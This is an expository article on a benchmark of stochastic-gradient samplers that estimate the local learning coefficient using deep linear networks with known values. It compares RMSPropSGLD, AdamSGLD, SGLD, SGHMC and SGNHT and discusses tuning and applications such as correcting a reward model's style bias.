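If both matrices are zero, all three families meet at that point. The largest family has codimension 3, so the LLC is 3/2. A non-degenerate minimum in eight parameters would have an LLC of 4. When the tolerance ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the volume of almost-optimal parameters shrinks by a factor of about 1,000 if both matrices are zero, 10,000 if only W₂ is zero, and 100 million at the non-degenerate minimum.

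The point where both matrices are zero also shows why the Hessian isn't enough to determine the LLC. The loss there contains only fourth-degree terms, so every second derivative is zero. Halving the number of curved directions, which works at the first point, would give an LLC of 0 instead of 3/2.

### Special and generic parameters

The revised benchmark has two sets of test parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland construct the "special" parameters to have the lowest possible LLC, so that Aoyagi's formula gives its exact value. They choose the "generic" parameters more randomly, and these can be less degenerate, with a higher LLC.

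Finding the LLC of a generic parameter requires knowing which families of solutions pass through it. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi describe each parameter by its rank pattern, which lists the rank of every layer and every product of consecutive layers. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Two parameters have the same rank pattern exactly when a change of basis between the layers turns one into the other, so parameters with the same pattern also have the same LLC. In the 2 × 2 example, six patterns give a product of zero. The LLC is 2 for the two patterns in which one layer has rank 2 and the other is zero, and 3/2 for the other four.

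In 2024, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved the codimension formula only for a network's lowest LLC. They expected a local version to hold at every solution but left it to future work. Hitchcock and Hoogland use a local formula in their calculations for generic parameters and state it as a theorem in the revised paper.

They generate a test parameter as follows.

1. They draw a depth N and a width d at random. Every layer has the same width.
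2. They fill each layer with zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in any row or column. Such a layer is a partial permutation matrix, which passes some coordinates on, possibly in a different order, and deletes the rest. For a special parameter, every layer has the same r ones at the start of its diagonal, where r is at most half the width. For a generic parameter, they draw a separate rank for each layer and shuffle its rows and columns, starting again if the product of all the layers is zero.
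3. They calculate the LLC of this simple parameter.
4. They draw random invertible matrices P₀, ..., P_N and replace each layer W_i by P_i W_i P_(i−1)⁻¹.

The last step disguises the parameter without changing its LLC. With two layers, the new product is

(P₂W₂P₁⁻¹)(P₁W₁P₀⁻¹) = P₂(W₂W₁)P₀⁻¹

so the inner matrices cancel. The outer ones change the function that the network computes, and Hitchcock and Hoogland take this new function as the target, so the loss is still minimal. The whole operation is an invertible change of coordinates, which leaves the LLC unchanged.

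Each P_i is a random rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch and another random rotation or reflection. The stretch factors lie between about 0.61 and 1.65, which keeps the weights numerically stable. The resulting weights are no longer mostly zeros and are about as large as those of a network at the start of training. The change of basis probably makes the comparison between samplers fairer, because many flat directions line up with individual weights beforehand. That alignment could favour a sampler such as RMSPropSGLD, a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size of each weight separately.

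For generic parameters, the third step is the hardest. The software looks for rank patterns that are at least as large as the parameter's own in every entry, have the same rank for the full product, and can't be made any larger. Each pattern corresponds to a family of solutions that passes through the parameter. The software finds a pattern by solving an integer optimisation problem, adds a constraint that excludes that pattern, and repeats until none are left. The largest family determines the LLC.

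Hitchcock and Hoogland start the sampler at the test parameter, where they know the true LLC, and run it for 50,000 steps on batches of 500 examples from a dataset of one million. They discard the first 90% of the steps and estimate the LLC from the rest. They repeat this on 100 networks for each setting and record the relative error. They also check how often the estimates rank pairs of networks correctly, because researchers who follow an LLC through training usually care more about its changes than its absolute value. In the first version, 100 runs on networks of about 100 million parameters took around seven hours on one H100 GPU, so testing a new sampler takes fairly little compute.

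### What the revision fixed

Lau and colleagues had already compared SGLD's estimates with Aoyagi's formula on DLNs of up to 100 million parameters and reported good agreement. They generated the networks by drawing random weights and setting some rows or columns to zero to lower the rank of some layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated theirs the same way in the first version of the benchmark.

But a parameter chosen like this may not be among the most degenerate solutions, which are the only ones whose LLC Aoyagi's formula gives. For any other solution the formula gives a lower bound, so we can use it to detect estimates that are too low but not ones that are too high. In the 2 × 2 example with W₁ the identity and W₂ zero, a correct estimate of 2 would appear 33% too high.

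The gap can also be substantial in larger networks. Suppose a network has ten layers of width 100, one with rank 50 and the rest invertible. Once the other layers are given, the condition on the product fixes all 10,000 entries of the rank-50 layer, so the true LLC is 5,000. Aoyagi's formula gives 4,437.5, so a perfect estimate would look 13% too high. This error is hard to see in a comparison across networks of very different sizes, but it is large enough to distort a ranking of samplers.

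The revised benchmark removes this ambiguity, and its generic parameters show whether a sampler that works at very degenerate solutions also works at less degenerate ones. The test by Lau and colleagues was closer to practice in one respect, because they also estimated the LLC at minima that SGD had found. Those estimates were no less accurate. Hitchcock and Hoogland start from an exact solution, which isolates the sampler's own error but leaves out any error from a trained network not being quite at a minimum.

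### Where the benchmark stops

The calculation for generic parameters is feasible only for networks with up to about 10,000 parameters. Each optimisation problem is manageable, but the number of maximal rank patterns grows too quickly with depth and width. For larger networks, with up to about 100 million parameters, the benchmark covers only special parameters, and training may not end at one of them.

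DLNs also lack some kinds of degeneracy, so a sampler could do well on every DLN and still fail on a network that has them. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call DLNs "mildly singular" because their lowest LLC is always exactly half the codimension of the solutions. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit, and the LLC can be much lower. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the example of a network with one hidden unit that raises its input to the power r, so the network computes b(ax)^r, where a and b are its two weights. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to b²a^(2r), and the solutions are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. These have codimension 1, so the upper limit is 1/2, but the lowest LLC is 1/(2r), or 1/6 for r = 3.

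Mathematicians don't have exact LLCs for most nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds, which could show that a sampler's estimate is too high but not that it is too low. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe DLNs as a first step and call for a wider set of degenerate test models. Small polynomial networks with known LLCs are obvious candidates.

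## Which samplers measure the local learning coefficient best?

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers and recommend RMSPropSGLD. On networks of a million parameters or more, RMSPropSGLD and the closely related AdamSGLD gave accurate LLC estimates over a wider range of step sizes than the other three. On much smaller networks, two samplers that work quite differently did best.

### The five samplers

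All five samplers combine the gradient of the loss, a pull towards the starting point and Gaussian noise. Plain SGLD uses one step size for every weight, which works poorly when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss curves 10,000 times more sharply in one direction than in another. A step that covers half the distance to the minimum in the steep direction covers only 1/20,000 of the distance in the flat one. The sampler then needs about 20,000 steps to spread out in the flat direction, and until it has, the average loss and the LLC estimate are too low. Larger steps overshoot in the steep direction, which makes the estimate too high and can eventually make the sampler diverge.

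RMSPropSGLD gives each weight its own step size. Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced it in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (2015). If g is the gradient of the loss on the current batch, the benchmark's version updates weight i as follows:

v_t[i] = b · v_(t−1)[i] + (1 − b) · g_t[i]²

s_t[i] = s / (√v̂_t[i] + a)

w_(t+1)[i] = w_t[i] − (s_t[i]/2) × [nβ · g_t[i] + γ(w_t[i] − w*[i])] + √s_t[i] × (Gaussian noise)

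The first line keeps a running average of the squared gradient, and v̂ is that average adjusted for the early steps. The constant b sets how far back the average reaches, and the constant a prevents division by a number close to zero. The larger a weight's gradients, the smaller its steps and the less noise it gets. In the example above, the imbalance falls from 10,000 to about 100 if each direction corresponds to a single weight.

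The scaling also limits how far one steep gradient can move a weight. The average is always at least 1 − b times the current squared gradient. With b = 0.99, a common choice, the gradient therefore moves a weight by at most 5 · s · nβ in one step. This resembles the limit that "tamed" samplers impose, and it probably helps on deep linear networks.

AdamSGLD scales its steps in the same way but follows a running average of recent gradients instead of the current one, as the Adam optimiser does. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives each weight a velocity. At each step, the gradient, the pull and the noise change the velocity, friction removes a fixed fraction of it, and the weight moves by the resulting velocity. The stochastic gradient Nosé-Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) also uses velocities, but it raises the friction when the weights are moving too fast for the target temperature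 and lowers it when they are moving too slowly. This compensates for the extra noise from small batches. Neither SGHMC nor SGNHT scales the steps separately for each weight.

### Results on large networks

The main comparison uses special parameters, the highly degenerate solutions whose LLC comes from Aoyagi's formula. Hitchcock and Hoogland sorted the networks into four size classes of roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. In each class they tested every sampler at a range of step sizes, with γ = 1 and nβ at about 72,400. They ran only one chain per network because they preferred to use the compute to test more networks.

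Every sampler had some step size at which its average relative error was about zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better combined low average error with low variance. The wider range is the more useful advantage, because nobody can tune the step size against the true LLC on an ordinary network.

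The same two samplers were better at ordering pairs of large networks by LLC. They ordered the pairs well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values, probably because small steps keep every chain from spreading fully, which makes all the estimates too low by similar proportions. The ordering test is also easier than comparing checkpoints of one network, the task it stands for. Networks in one class differ widely in depth and width, so their LLCs can be far apart, while two neighbouring checkpoints may have nearly the same LLC.

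RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD differ in how they fail. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jump to orders of magnitude more than d/2, the highest possible LLC for a network with d parameters. Its loss trace, the plot of the loss against the sampling step, also shows large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its traces don't clearly show that the step size is too large. Hitchcock and Hoogland count RMSPropSGLD's sudden failure as an advantage, since it lets users who have no true value to check against see that something is wrong.

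The two adaptive samplers' lead varies with model size. At 100,000 parameters they still appear better, but less clearly. At 100 million they remain the best, though by a narrower margin than at 10 million. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the size of the problem. The results give little basis for extrapolating to models with billions of parameters.

### Results on small networks

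The revised benchmark also compares special parameters with generic ones, which can be less degenerate. This comparison uses networks with at most about 10,000 parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland gave each sampler the step size that made it most accurate on average.

SGHMC and SGNHT estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) best overall. Plain SGLD nearly matched them at generic parameters but underestimated the LLC at special ones, and increasing its step size mostly produced more numerical failures. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated the LLC at generic parameters but overestimated it only mildly, if at all, at special ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

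The overestimation could matter for developmental interpretability. If a network moves from a very degenerate solution to a less degenerate one during training, its LLC rises, and a sampler with this bias would exaggerate the rise but still order the two checkpoints correctly. The comparison doesn't scale to large networks, so it's unknown whether the bias persists in them.

### The missing correction term

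One possible cause is that the benchmark's RMSPropSGLD leaves out the original algorithm's correction term, Γ, which depends on how the step sizes change as the weights move. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) explains that a sampler needs this term to settle into the right distribution if its step scaling depends on the weights, but that practical implementations typically omit it.

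According to *Bayesian Sparse learning with preconditioned stochastic gradient MCMC and its applications* (2020), Li and colleagues apparently also ignored Γ in practice and kept b constant, which adds a permanent bias of order (1 − b)²/b³ to the mean squared error. For b = 0.99 this is about 0.0001 times an unknown constant, so the harm may well be small.

In a simple case, omitting the correction makes the LLC estimate too high. Suppose a model has a single weight w with loss w², and the step size responds instantly to the gradient. Without the correction, the sampler takes small steps where the loss is steep, so it spends too long there. It draws w with probability proportional to |w| · exp(−nβw²) instead of exp(−nβw²), which gives an LLC estimate of 1 instead of 1/2. In practice, the running average covers about 100 steps and the gradients contain a lot of batch noise, so the step sizes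 respond much less and the error should be far smaller.

The direction of the error fits the benchmark, in which only the two samplers with scaled steps systematically overestimated at generic parameters. But the same calculation for w⁴ gives 1 instead of the true value of 1/4, a larger proportional error at the more degenerate minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland found the overestimation mainly at less degenerate minima, so the missing term is at best part of the explanation. Freezing the step sizes after the discarded steps would test whether the term contributes, because Γ is zero when the step sizes are constant.

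### A check on a language model

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared SGLD with RMSPropSGLD on a small language model, an attention-only transformer with four layers of eight heads each. They trained it for 75,000 steps on a filtered version of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They estimated the LLC of individual heads at checkpoints throughout training, using four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003.

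No one knows the true LLCs here, so the experiment can only compare stability. For the head presented, the second in the third layer, RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes, and its loss traces had far fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned no number, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate one.

On the small generic networks, RMSPropSGLD's estimates varied less than at special parameters but were still too high, so consistent estimates aren't necessarily accurate. The check does show that the sampler is stable on networks with nonlinearities too. The check is also quick to repeat, since each curve took about 15 minutes on one Google TPU v4 chip.

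### How to estimate an LLC in practice

These results make RMSPropSGLD a reasonable default for large networks. Hitchcock and colleagues describe how they tune it in their 2026 work on susceptibilities, and the same procedure is suitable for estimating the LLC. They try values of the step size, nβ and γ on a logarithmic scale at several checkpoints, run several independent chains, and judge each combination by its loss traces.

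In a healthy trace, the loss rises, then fluctuates randomly around a stable mean. Hitchcock and colleagues reject a setting if the trace has large spikes or keeps drifting, if successive values are strongly correlated, or if the chains level off at different losses. They look for a single setting that works at all the selected checkpoints. If they can't find one, they use more steps or larger batches. After the full run, they inspect the traces again, this time at every checkpoint.

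Using one setting throughout is important because the estimate depends on the setting. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports LLC estimates for one trained model with only the sampler's settings varied. The estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ at each of several step sizes. Two estimates made with different settings therefore may not be comparable, even if both sets of traces look healthy.

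Researchers can also calibrate the sampler on networks with known LLCs before using it elsewhere. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which Hoogland co-wrote, does this with a deep linear network. RMSPropSGLD again did better than plain SGLD, and the choice of a and b hardly mattered within a certain range, so there were fewer settings to tune.

An estimate above d/2, where d is the number of weights the sampler varies, shows that the sampling failed. An estimate near zero may mean that the steps were too small for the sampler to leave its starting point. Between these extremes, the order of the estimates is more reliable than their values, but a small difference between neighbouring checkpoints should be confirmed with several chains.

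### What region does a chain explore?

Hitchcock and Hoogland think mathematicians might prove convergence for posteriors confined to a bounded region, but this wouldn't explain why the samplers work in the benchmark, where nothing strictly confines them. They consider the "effective support" of a chain, the region it explores in practice, a central open question.

The pull is the obvious candidate for what sets this region. In a direction where the loss has second derivative h, a fully converged sampler adds

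½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the LLC estimate. If h is much larger than γ/nβ, the direction counts for the full 1/2. If h is much smaller, the pull holds the samples so close to the start that the direction hardly counts. The threshold γ/nβ is about 0.000014 in the benchmark, so the pull barely affects the estimate there.

A sampler can also run for too few steps to explore its whole posterior. With γ = 1, the pull allows each weight to spread by about 1 in a flat direction, but a plain SGLD chain with a step size of 10⁻⁷ spreads by only about 0.07 in 50,000 steps.

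A correct estimate may even depend on the chain staying near its starting point. In the earlier example of two 2 × 2 matrices whose product should be zero, the LLC is 2 when W₁ is the identity and W₂ is zero. Changing one diagonal entry of W₁ from 1 to 0 gives another solution, whose LLC is 3/2. With γ = 1 and a large nβ, a chain that started at the first solution and fully explored its posterior would spend most of its time near solutions of the second kind and give an estimate close to 3/2. A chain that stayed near the first solution could give the right answer, 2. So proving that the sampler converges to its whole posterior would not be enough to show that the LLC estimate is right.

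### Methods that rely on local sampling

Researchers now use local samples for much more than estimating the LLC. A susceptibility is, up to sign, the covariance across these samples between a measure of the network's behaviour and the change in loss that a shift in the data would cause. Bayesian influence functions use the covariance between the losses on two examples to estimate how training on one affects the other. The loss kernel, which Maxwell Adam, Zach Furman and Hoogland proposed in 2025, collects such covariances for many pairs to show which examples the network treats as similar.

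The benchmark doesn't test such covariances, but one can check influence functions independently by retraining the network without an example and seeing what changes. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* makes this comparison and finds that the agreement changes smoothly with the sampler's settings. Its main results use the settings that agreed best with retraining, so they may look better than results from settings chosen in advance.

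The largest practical test so far is *Patterning in Practice* by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026). They studied a nine-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train a language model to give better ones. It gave higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. They used RMSPropSGLD, citing the benchmark in support, to estimate how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the model's loss on easy, normal and hard test questions. In the hard ones, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. They then calculated weights that should reduce the bias and retrained the model with them.

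Accuracy on the hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy on the easy ones, where style had pointed to the right answer, fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In a single run with weights based only on answer length, accuracy rose by about 30 points on hard questions but fell by 41 on easy ones. The samples therefore contained useful information beyond length, even though Wang and colleagues drew only 400.

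Wang and colleagues used γ = 50,000 and nβ = 300, so their threshold γ/nβ was about 167, more than ten million times higher than the benchmark's. The two losses aren't on the same scale, but the pull must have shaped these samples much more than the benchmark's. They also set the constant a to 0.1, and in a network this large the gradient of a single weight is probably far smaller. In that case nearly all the weights had the same step size, and the sampler behaved much like plain SGLD. The successful retraining is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that the benchmark's ranking of samplers holds at this scale.

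Several other papers have adopted scaled steps. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses them to estimate LLCs for transformers, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) does so in reinforcement learning, where regret replaces the loss.

Plain SGLD is also still in use. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a large set of estimates made with it, with step sizes scaled by hand from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for one attention head down to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a full model. The chains have only 160 to 210 steps, and the averages include the early steps that the benchmark would discard. Since a chain normally starts at a low loss, including those steps tends to lower the estimate.
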